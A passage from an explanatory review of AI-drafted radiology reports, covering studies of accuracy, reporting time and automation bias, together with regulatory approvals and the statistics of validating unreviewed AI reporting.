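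Radiologists rated 800 reports, half from each period, without knowing which had started as drafts. The Northwestern paper reports no significant difference in clinical accuracy or in the kinds of error. Radiologists later issued corrections to 17 of the reports that used drafts and 16 of those that did not, though these counts leave out any mistakes that nobody noticed. Both results are reassuring about common errors but are weak evidence about rare ones. If drafts raised the rate of serious errors from 2% to 3%, only about four more reports in a group of 400 would contain one.

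The study was not randomised. The radiologists had to select the template that contained the draft, so they may have used the draft more on X-rays where they expected it to help.

The hospitals also spent 11 weeks testing software that searched the drafts for unexpected pneumothoraces needing urgent attention, without showing its alerts to anyone. It checked the drafts for 97,651 X-rays and flagged 78, of which 56 showed a pneumothorax. It caught 24 of the 33 urgent cases that the radiologists had reported and called the treating team about. In the other nine, the draft stated that there was no significant pneumothorax, although the radiologists described eight of these as small or uncertain.

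The alerts were ready after a median of 24 seconds, while the radiologists' notifications came after 24.5 minutes. A draft can catch human errors as well as introduce new ones. In one case, the emergency department sent home a patient with a large pneumothorax because the preliminary reading had missed it, and called the patient back six hours later.

### Where the time goes

Other studies report anything from large time savings to lost time. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested drafts on 296 patients at three Chinese hospitals. For each patient, two junior radiologists wrote separate reports on the X-ray, one starting from a draft and the other without one. A senior radiologist then revised and signed the result. The juniors with drafts were faster, and their reports scored higher for quality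 (4.36 against 4.12).

At least three of the expert judges preferred the unedited draft to the unaided junior's report in 30.4% of cases. When a junior had edited the draft, that figure rose to 54.3%.

Sridharan, Png and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, studied a simpler tool at a hospital in Singapore. A detection program suggests findings, the radiologist accepts or rejects each one, and software puts the accepted ones into a template. Eight radiologists reported 1,054 chest X-rays without the tool, then reported the same X-rays with it at least four weeks later.

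Several other studies are smaller or less direct. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a systematic review, describes a study of draft chest X-ray reports in which radiologists also became more sensitive to several findings, such as a widened mediastinum (84.3% to 90.8%). One of that study's authors worked for the model's developer. In *NV-Reason-CT* (2026), radiologists edited draft CT reports and reported how long they took, but the researchers did not measure the accuracy of the finished reports. The model in *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation* suggested diagnoses for brain MRI scans from written findings, without receiving the images. In *Assessing workflow impact and clinical utility of AI-assisted brain aneurysm detection*, one junior and one senior radiologist tested software that marks possible aneurysms,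 which are bulges in an artery.

| What the radiologist received | Study | Time without AI → with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Draft chest X-ray report | Bai and colleagues | 148 → 121 seconds |
| Draft chest X-ray report | Described in *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* | 34 → 20 seconds |
| Draft CT report | *NV-Reason-CT* | 26 → 13 minutes |
| Suggested chest X-ray findings | Sridharan and colleagues | 120 → 32 seconds |
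| Suggested brain MRI diagnosis | *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation* | 61 → 53 seconds |
| Suggested aneurysms, junior reader | *Assessing workflow impact and clinical utility of AI-assisted brain aneurysm detection* | 107 → 122 seconds |
| Suggested aneurysms, senior reader | Same study | 89 → 103 seconds |

Drafting only the impression can create extra editing. In *An open-source fine-tuned large language model for radiological impression generation* (Serapio, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2024), radiologists edited impressions written by a model or by another radiologist. According to Huang and colleagues' systematic review, the model's impressions took 18.3 seconds to edit and had 12.3 words changed, compared with 12.2 seconds and 5.7 words for the radiologists' impressions. The model's text therefore needed more correction than a colleague's, but these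 figures don't show that editing it takes longer than writing an impression from scratch.

Using a draft may not save time, even when it needs little editing. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), a small study outside radiology, three physicians changed an estimated 8.3% of the drafts' content but did not report saving significant time. They were responsible for every statement, so they still had to check the text they left unchanged.

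Radiologists saved the most time on X-rays that the program classed as normal. In Singapore, the median time for these fell by 90%, from two minutes to 12 seconds, compared with 36% for the most urgent X-rays. Another study in the systematic review of AI and human interpretation covered 18,680 chest X-rays and found that detection software saved time only when it flagged nothing. Radiologists apparently work faster when the software reports no abnormality. This is reasonable if the software rarely misses anything, but a film with a missed nodule looks the same on the worklist as a truly normal one.

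The Singapore study cannot show whether this happened, because it did not assess accuracy. The radiologists removed at least one suggested finding in 46.7% of cases and added one that the program had missed in 3.1%. These figures could mean that the program raised many false alarms and missed little, or that the radiologists checked its suggestions carefully but searched less carefully for anything else. Some of the speed-up may have other causes, since everyone used the tool in the second session and a different system recorded the times.

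### The First Read study

Aidoc, which makes First Read, has released the largest comparison of accuracy so far, described in Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026). Specialist radiologists reviewed more than 20,000 chest X-ray and CT cases using a scale adapted from RADPEER, without knowing which reports had involved First Read.

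| | Without First Read | With First Read |
|---|---|---|
| CT: reviewer agreed with the report | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| CT: clinically significant discrepancy | 4.4% | 2.4% |
| Chest X-ray: reviewer agreed with the report | 93.9% | 96.2% |
| Chest X-ray: clinically significant discrepancy | 4.8% | 3.3% |

That is 20 fewer reports with a clinically significant discrepancy per 1,000 CT scans, and 15 fewer per 1,000 X-rays. If the drafts caused the difference, the benefit would be substantial, but the Northwestern study did not find it.

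The study's weak point is that the two groups may not have been comparable. In its summary of the design, Aidoc mentions blinding but not random assignment, and blinding can't correct for differences between the groups. If the radiologists who used First Read were more careful to begin with, worked at quieter hospitals or read simpler scans, their reports would have had fewer discrepancies even without it. Aidoc has a commercial interest in the result, and it calls the study preliminary and First Read investigational.

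The study also measured only the finished reports. About 24 in every 1,000 CT reports written with First Read still had a clinically significant discrepancy, and the published rates do not show how many of these discrepancies were already in the draft.

### When the AI is wrong

Researchers can test whether people catch a machine's errors by planting some in its output. In most of these experiments, the output was a category, a score or a mark on the image rather than a full draft report. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, suggests that fluent text could mislead readers more than these simpler outputs because it conveys more confidence. The review found no study that had tested this directly.

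The review's clearest example is an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. The researchers chose a category to suggest for each mammogram, and the radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

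| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Inexperienced readers were affected most, but even very experienced ones got more than half of these mammograms wrong. The table somewhat overstates the harm, because the middle column shows accuracy with good advice rather than without any advice. Neighbouring BI-RADS categories can also be hard to tell apart, so a wrong one is easier to accept than, say, a large pneumothorax that is not there.

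People defer to other people as well as to machines. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, who gave doctors advice written by people but labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made the doctors less accurate whichever label it carried. Consultants who edit trainees' drafts presumably face the same risk, and hospitals have accepted that arrangement for decades. One model, however, can repeat the same mistake in thousands of drafts.

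Wrong AI output did less damage in experiments where people had already given their own answer. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants interpreted X-rays, saw the AI's answer with a heat map of the areas it was based on, and could then change their own. Correct feedback raised accuracy by 13.4 percentage points, and wrong feedback lowered it by 4.8. Among students, wrong feedback lowered accuracy by 9.6 points, twice as much.

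*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) asked pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images before and after seeing an AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, the experts moved their estimate across a 25% cut-off to agree with the AI. Of these changes, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Experts under time pressure did not abandon right answers more often, but when they did, their estimates were further off than those of experts without time pressure.

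These experiments used different tasks from the mammogram study, so they cannot prove that answering first protected people. Some readers may also have stuck to their first answer out of stubbornness, which helps only when that answer is right.

The harm done by wrong output depends on how often the AI is wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial of AI support for diagnosing lung tissue, in which the model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings (2.3%). Pathologists became less accurate after seeing its output in 32 readings (0.6%), and 12 of these met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction. They were more accurate overall with the model than without it. Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of their later suggestions wrong, which helps in studying mistakes but is a poor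 guide to how often a good product would make them.

### A benefit on average and a harm to some patients

The trials that favour drafts and the experiments that warn against them can both be right. Suppose 100 patients each have one important finding. The model includes 80 of these findings in its drafts and omits 20. The numbers below are invented:

| Findings | Missed by a radiologist working alone | Missed by a radiologist reviewing drafts |
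|---|---|---|
| 80 that the draft includes | 6 | 2 |
| 20 that the draft omits | 4 | 6 |
| All 100 | 10 | 8 |

Drafts reduce the total number of missed findings by a fifth. But when the model misses a finding, the radiologist is 50% more likely to miss it than without a draft. Researchers would see only the improvement if they counted errors in all finished reports, and only the harm if they studied just the cases the model got wrong.

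The overall benefit would also disappear if radiologists relaxed a little more and missed eight of the 20 omitted findings, which would bring the total back to ten. A better model would omit fewer findings, but after hundreds of good drafts in a row, radiologists may search less carefully for the ones it does omit. To find out which effect is larger, a hospital would have to keep the original drafts, identify their errors and count how many reached the signed reports.

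### Can explanations or training help?

Explanations are a weak safeguard against AI errors. Participants in the X-ray experiment lost accuracy when the AI was wrong, even though they had a heat map. Persuasive explanations also backfired in the chest imaging study described earlier.

Agreement between a reader and an AI can also be misleading. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainees reassessed mammograms after seeing an AI's output. They changed ratings about as often because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked as because they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, it was mainly because they trusted the AI. Those trainees may have become surer of an answer without looking at the image again.

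Training looks more promising. *Boosting LLM-assisted diagnosis* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) reports that a ten-minute tutorial on using a language model improved radiology trainees' performance on brain MRI scans. Trainees could perform better overall without catching more of the model's mistakes, so a hospital would still need to test its staff on drafts with known errors.

*Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (Wu, 2026) recommends that trainees interpret an image themselves before they see the AI's assessment, and that they discuss cases in which the AI was wrong. Reading first should also help radiologists catch omissions, because a radiologist who has already spotted a nodule will notice that the draft does not mention it. However, a radiologist who reads every film fully before opening the draft saves only typing time, and the Singapore radiologists could hardly have done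 that in 12 seconds.

### Loss of skill

Experienced readers were harder to mislead in the mammogram experiment, and students were the easiest to mislead in the X-ray one. *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025) also suggests that experience matters. Senior radiologists and trainees both rated original reports above generated ones, but the gap was wider among the seniors, possibly because they were better at spotting the model's errors. Review therefore depends on a skill that radiologists have so far learned by reading thousands of scans without a draft.

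Wu calls the danger for trainees "never-skilling". A radiologist who has always worked with drafts may never learn to find a faint nodule unaided or to work out a list of possible diagnoses, and so may not recognise when a draft is wrong. Established radiologists could also lose skills they no longer practise. Wu treats the effect of AI on trainees as an open question. The trials of draft reports described above lasted months at most, too short for a generation of radiologists to train with drafts.

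Draft reports put at risk the skill that radiologists need to check them. One reason to worry less is that radiology has given up skills before. Wu notes that CT and MRI made some of the expertise in reading conventional X-rays less important, and few people regret it. But nobody needed that expertise to check CT or MRI.

Wu suggests that trainees regularly work without AI. Hospitals could also have consultants read a small random sample of scans without it. This would keep them in practice, show whether their unaided accuracy was falling, and provide the randomised comparison that the Northwestern study lacked.

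## What regulators allow and what unreviewed use would have to prove

Regulators still expect a doctor to check the software's output for nearly every imaging report. The main exceptions in radiology are European programs that sign off images they class as clearly normal.

| Product | Output | Status in late 2026 | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Read (Aidoc), Cognita CXR, Harrison.ai's drafting software | Draft reports | US: designated, not cleared | A radiologist |
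| Chest XRay (DeepHealth), qXR-Detect (Qure.ai) | Marks on chest X-rays | US: cleared | The doctor reading the X-ray |
| M4CXR (Deepnoid) | Draft chest X-ray reports | South Korea: approved | The doctor reading the X-ray |
| ChestLink (Oxipit) | Normal chest X-ray reports | EU: certified | Nobody, if ChestLink clears the X-ray |
| Vara | Normal mammogram reports | EU: certified | Nobody, if Vara clears the mammogram |

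### Designation, clearance and approval

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has given Breakthrough Device Designation to at least three systems that draft reports from images. Mosaic Clinical Technologies, which owns Cognita, announced the first in March 2026. Aidoc followed in June and Harrison.ai in late November.

Breakthrough designation speeds up the FDA's review but does not permit a company to sell the product. Companies get more regular contact with the agency, priority in the review and sometimes a more flexible trial design, according to *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods* (Palmer, 2026). In June, none of the draft-report tools Palmer described had FDA authorisation, and radiology practices were using them only in approved research studies. Harrison.ai's software was still investigational in November, according to the company's announcement,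 *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation for Foundation Model Based Draft Radiology* (2026). Designation does not guarantee later authorisation. The announcement reports that 16% of designated devices have ever received marketing authorisation, though some of the others are probably still in development.

A designation can also cover less than the product does. Reuter (2026) reports in *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays* that First Read drafts text on more than 100 findings, but Palmer reports that its designation covers detecting and describing four life-threatening ones.

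Harrison.ai's announcement reported that drafts cut reporting time by 49% in a pilot study. In the company's internal test on 14 urgent findings, the drafts included an average of 63% of the abnormalities that an unaided radiologist had missed. Both results support using drafts as an aid. For unreviewed use, the more important number is how many abnormalities the drafts missed that a radiologist would have found.

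DeepHealth's Chest XRay, which the FDA cleared in September, is narrower in scope and marks suspected abnormalities in four categories, such as nodules and air or fluid around the lung (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth*, 2026). The clearance is for adjunctive use (Hall, *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod*, 2026), meaning the software supports a doctor's own reading. Qure.ai's qXR-Detect also marks findings and does not write reports.

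A company can test four categories one at a time, but a draft report may mention any of thousands of findings, each with a side, a size and a change since the last scan. Cognita's chief executive told Palmer that testing every finding separately "would be infeasible". Checking for more findings also produces more false alarms. If a model checks for 100 unrelated findings with a specificity of 99% for each, it will report at least one false finding in about 63% of healthy patients.

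South Korea has gone further than the United States. Its Ministry of Food and Drug Safety published a guideline on reviewing generative AI devices in early 2025 (Chu, 2025, *South Korea issues world's first generative AI medical device guideline*). In June 2026, Deepnoid announced that the ministry had approved M4CXR, which drafts chest X-ray reports covering 41 types of finding. According to Kim (2026, *DEEPNOID Inc. Receives Product Approval from the Ministry of Food and Drug*), the company's retrospective trial at several hospitals found M4CXR's rate of incorrect diagnoses "not inferior" to that of radiologists. The result held for outpatients, inpatients, emergency patients and people having health checks.

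"Not inferior" means not worse by more than a margin chosen in advance. If radiologists were wrong in 5% of cases and the margin was 3 percentage points, a model that was wrong in 7% could pass a large enough trial. Such a trial also provides little evidence about rare, severe errors if it counts all incorrect diagnoses equally.

The approval is for software that helps a doctor interpret the X-ray. Korean chest radiologists have been cautious even about that. The Korean Society of Thoracic Radiology surveyed experts for its 2025 position statement, *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Drafting of Chest X-Ray Reports*. According to a summary by jryoungw in *AI 기반 판독문 생성*, the experts reached a positive consensus on only two points, that the drafting tool was reliable for health screening and that hospitals with radiologists could appropriately use it for screening if someone validated each report.

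### Rules for software that recommends treatment

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts from medical device regulation some software that advises health professionals. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images, and the professional must be able to review the basis for its advice independently. A program that suggests antibiotics to a doctor from a written report might therefore be exempt, but a multimodal model that gives the same advice from the X-ray itself would not be, nor would a program that advises patients directly.

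The European Union's Medical Device Regulation bases the level of scrutiny on the harm a wrong decision could cause. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa. It moves to class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously worsen a patient's health or lead to surgery, and to class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Software that chooses between surgery and palliative chemotherapy, as the models in Ankara did, would very likely be in class III.

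Both systems depend heavily on what the manufacturer intends the product to do. A company that offers a general chatbot without presenting it as a medical product has usually not had to prove that the chatbot can read scans, even if many patients use it for that.

### Software that signs off normal images

ChestLink is the best-known precedent for unreviewed reading. It received European certification in 2022 as a class IIb device, and its maker, Oxipit, now belongs to the imaging company Sectra. When ChestLink classifies a chest X-ray as normal with high confidence, it issues a normal report without a radiologist's involvement. It leaves all other X-rays to radiologists. Hardian Health's *Autonomous Radiology AI* argues that "partial autonomy" is a more accurate description than "autonomous".

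Oxipit (2022) describes a Finnish study in which ChestLink analysed 10,000 primary care X-rays with a sensitivity of 99.8% and a specificity of 36.4%. It sent almost every abnormal X-ray to a radiologist, along with nearly two-thirds of the normal ones, and missed no critical findings. AuntMinnie reported a Danish study of 1,529 patients in which ChestLink could have cleared up to 28% of the normal X-rays, and the researchers found no major mistakes.

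ChestLink misses so few abnormal X-rays because it clears so few normal ones, and its benefit depends on what share of a hospital's X-rays are normal. If it performed everywhere as it did in Finland, it would clear about 255 of every 1,000 X-rays in a clinic where 70% are normal, and about one in 425 of those cleared would be abnormal. In a hospital where only 30% are normal, it would clear about 111 of every 1,000, and about one in 79 of those would be abnormal, an error rate about five times the clinic's.

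Breast screening followed in September 2026, when the Berlin company Vara announced a class IIb certification. Its software can now report mammograms it classes as clearly normal on its own, while at least one radiologist reads each of the others, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage*. Screening suits this approach because most people screened are healthy. The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* cites the company's estimate that about 97% of screening images are normal. Vara cites a precedent outside radiology, IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes.

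These programs are weak precedents for letting a multimodal model report on its own. The main error a program can make when it only signs off normal images is clearing an abnormal one. It does not have to identify the correct lung, measure a nodule or decide whether an effusion has grown, and it does not write text that might mention a phone call. Images it cannot clear with confidence go to a radiologist. A multimodal model could do the same job if a hospital accepted only its normal reports, but it would first need a reliable confidence score, which the general models tested so far have mostly lacked.

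### How many error-free cases are enough

Suppose a regulator would accept unreviewed reports if fewer than 0.1% contained a severe error. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no severe errors in n independent reports is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

To bring the limit down to 0.1%, a study needs about 3,000 reports with no severe errors. If there is one severe error, it needs about 4,700 reports in total, and if there are two, about 6,300.

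Applied to ChestLink, the formula shows that a record with no major mistakes proves little. Even if every X-ray in the Danish study had been normal, the software would have cleared at most 428, and no major mistakes in 428 reports is compatible with a true rate of 0.7%. The Finnish study comes closer, because ChestLink could have cleared up to 3,640 X-rays, which gives an upper limit of 0.08% at best.

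A study of 3,000 reports would also reject many good systems. A system with a true severe-error rate of 0.05%, half the limit, would have only a 22% chance of completing the study without a severe error. To give that system about an 80% chance of passing, the study would need roughly 19,400 reports and would allow up to 12 severe errors.

Studies of rare diseases need far more patients, because only patients who have the disease can show whether the model misses it. To show that the model misses fewer than 1% of pneumothoraces, a study needs about 300 patients with a pneumothorax, and the model must miss none of them.

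| Patients who have the disease | Patients needed to show that the model misses under 5% | Patients needed to show that the model misses under 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 600 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 6,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 60,000 | 300,000 |

The Seoul study had only nine patients with pneumothorax, so even a model that found all nine could have a true miss rate of up to 28%.

The 0.1% limit is only an example, and radiologists might not meet it themselves. At Mayo, their rate of critical errors was 1.2% after senior review. Oxipit found clinically significant errors in 1 in 552 chest X-ray studies (0.18%). But it counted only misses that its software flagged and radiologists then confirmed, so it would not have found errors that the software also missed.

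A regulator could instead require a model to be about as safe as radiologists. If both made critical errors in 1.2% of reports, showing that the model was no more than half a percentage point worse would take about 5,900 reports from each. This is a fairer test for hospitals that have radiologists, but it is easier to pass if the radiologists chosen for the comparison make more errors.

### What the cases would have to be

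The 3,000 reports are useful only if they resemble those the model will write in practice. The safest way to ensure this is to include every eligible patient in order of arrival. Blurred films, failed uploads and unusable reports have to stay in the count. Researchers can add known cases of rare diseases to reach 300 more quickly, but they should analyse these separately. Archived cases tend to be the ones that somebody recognised, and researchers can't use them to measure how often the model raises false alarms in ordinary patients.

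The reference standard has to be independent of the original report. AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* describes a British evaluation that compared ChestLink's classifications with clinicians' reports on 82,761 X-rays. The sample is easily large enough, but the comparison cannot reveal findings that both ChestLink and the clinicians missed. Few patients with a normal X-ray have a CT scan that could confirm the result. A more practical standard would be a panel of radiologists who reread the images without seeing the model's report, plus a check of the patients' records a year later for cancers and emergency visits.

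Every hospital would also have to run its own test, because a model can rank first at one site and near the bottom at another. Oxipit's *What is 'autonomous reporting' in medical imaging?* describes how ChestLink first analyses the hospital's old X-rays, then produces preliminary reports that staff monitor, and only then reports on its own. Vara's monitoring system sets a separate threshold for each site.

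Local testing can take months. A hospital that takes 50 chest X-rays a day would collect 3,000 in two months, but if the software cleared only a quarter of them, it would take eight months to get 3,000 cleared reports. Smaller hospitals would have to pool their results and accept less certainty about each site.

Updates cause a further problem, because 3,000 error-free reports by one version are not evidence about the next. The FDA allows a company to agree in advance on which changes it may make and how it will test them, through a predetermined change control plan. AuntMinnie's *Qure.ai secures FDA clearance for chest x-ray CAD software* notes that qXR-Detect has one. For unreviewed reports, the plan should require the new version to pass a test on stored cases that the developer has never used for training. A new X-ray machine can have the same effect as an update, so Vara's system tracks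 changes in equipment.

Routine checks alone would be too slow to catch a bad update. Suppose a hospital accepts 30,000 unreviewed reports a year and a radiologist rereads 5% of them. If 0.1% of reports contain a severe error, the radiologist would expect to find one or two a year. If an update doubled that rate, the radiologist would expect to find three, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance. About 60 patients a year would then receive a report with a severe error, and most of those errors would be discovered only if the patient came back.

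### Where there is no radiologist

The best argument for a lower standard is that many patients have no radiologist to read their scan, and many more are waiting longer for one. Deepnoid presents M4CXR as an answer to a shortage of radiologists and the concentration of services around Seoul, according to Edaily (2026). Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026) cites research in which the time to interpret outpatient scans in the United States more than doubled between 2014 and 2023.

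Where no expert would otherwise read the X-rays, a model should be compared with the clinic's existing staff rather than with a radiologist. Suppose the staff miss 40% of patients with tuberculosis on X-ray and a model would miss 20%. The model would fail any standard described above, but refusing to use it would leave twice as many patients undiagnosed.

Clinic staff may not catch the model's errors, although the usual reply is that somebody does look at the film. A nurse or general doctor can examine the patient and may notice that a breathless man has no breath sounds on one side, but a confident "no pneumothorax" from the model could persuade them to ignore what they heard. Inexperienced readers were the easiest to mislead in the mammogram experiment, and clinics without a radiologist have few experienced readers. These clinics may also have older X-ray machines, patients with diseases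 that were rare in the training data, and nobody on site to notice when the model starts to fail. A false alarm also does more harm there if the nearest CT scanner is a day's journey away.

These objections are good reasons to run a trial, which would be much smaller than one that has to prove near-perfection. If staff miss 40% of tuberculosis cases alone and 20% when working with the model, a trial would need about 80 patients with tuberculosis in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If one patient in 20 has the disease, each group would need about 1,600 patients, or somewhat more if the trial assigns whole clinics instead of individual patients. The trial should count patients who got the right treatment, so that its result includes the harm from misplaced trust in the model.

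The argument is much weaker where a radiologist is available but slow, because patients can get some of the model's speed without depending on the model alone. A hospital with a two-day backlog can use a model to move urgent scans to the front of the queue and still have a radiologist read every scan. A clinic with an internet connection may be able to send its abnormal or doubtful films to a radiologist elsewhere.
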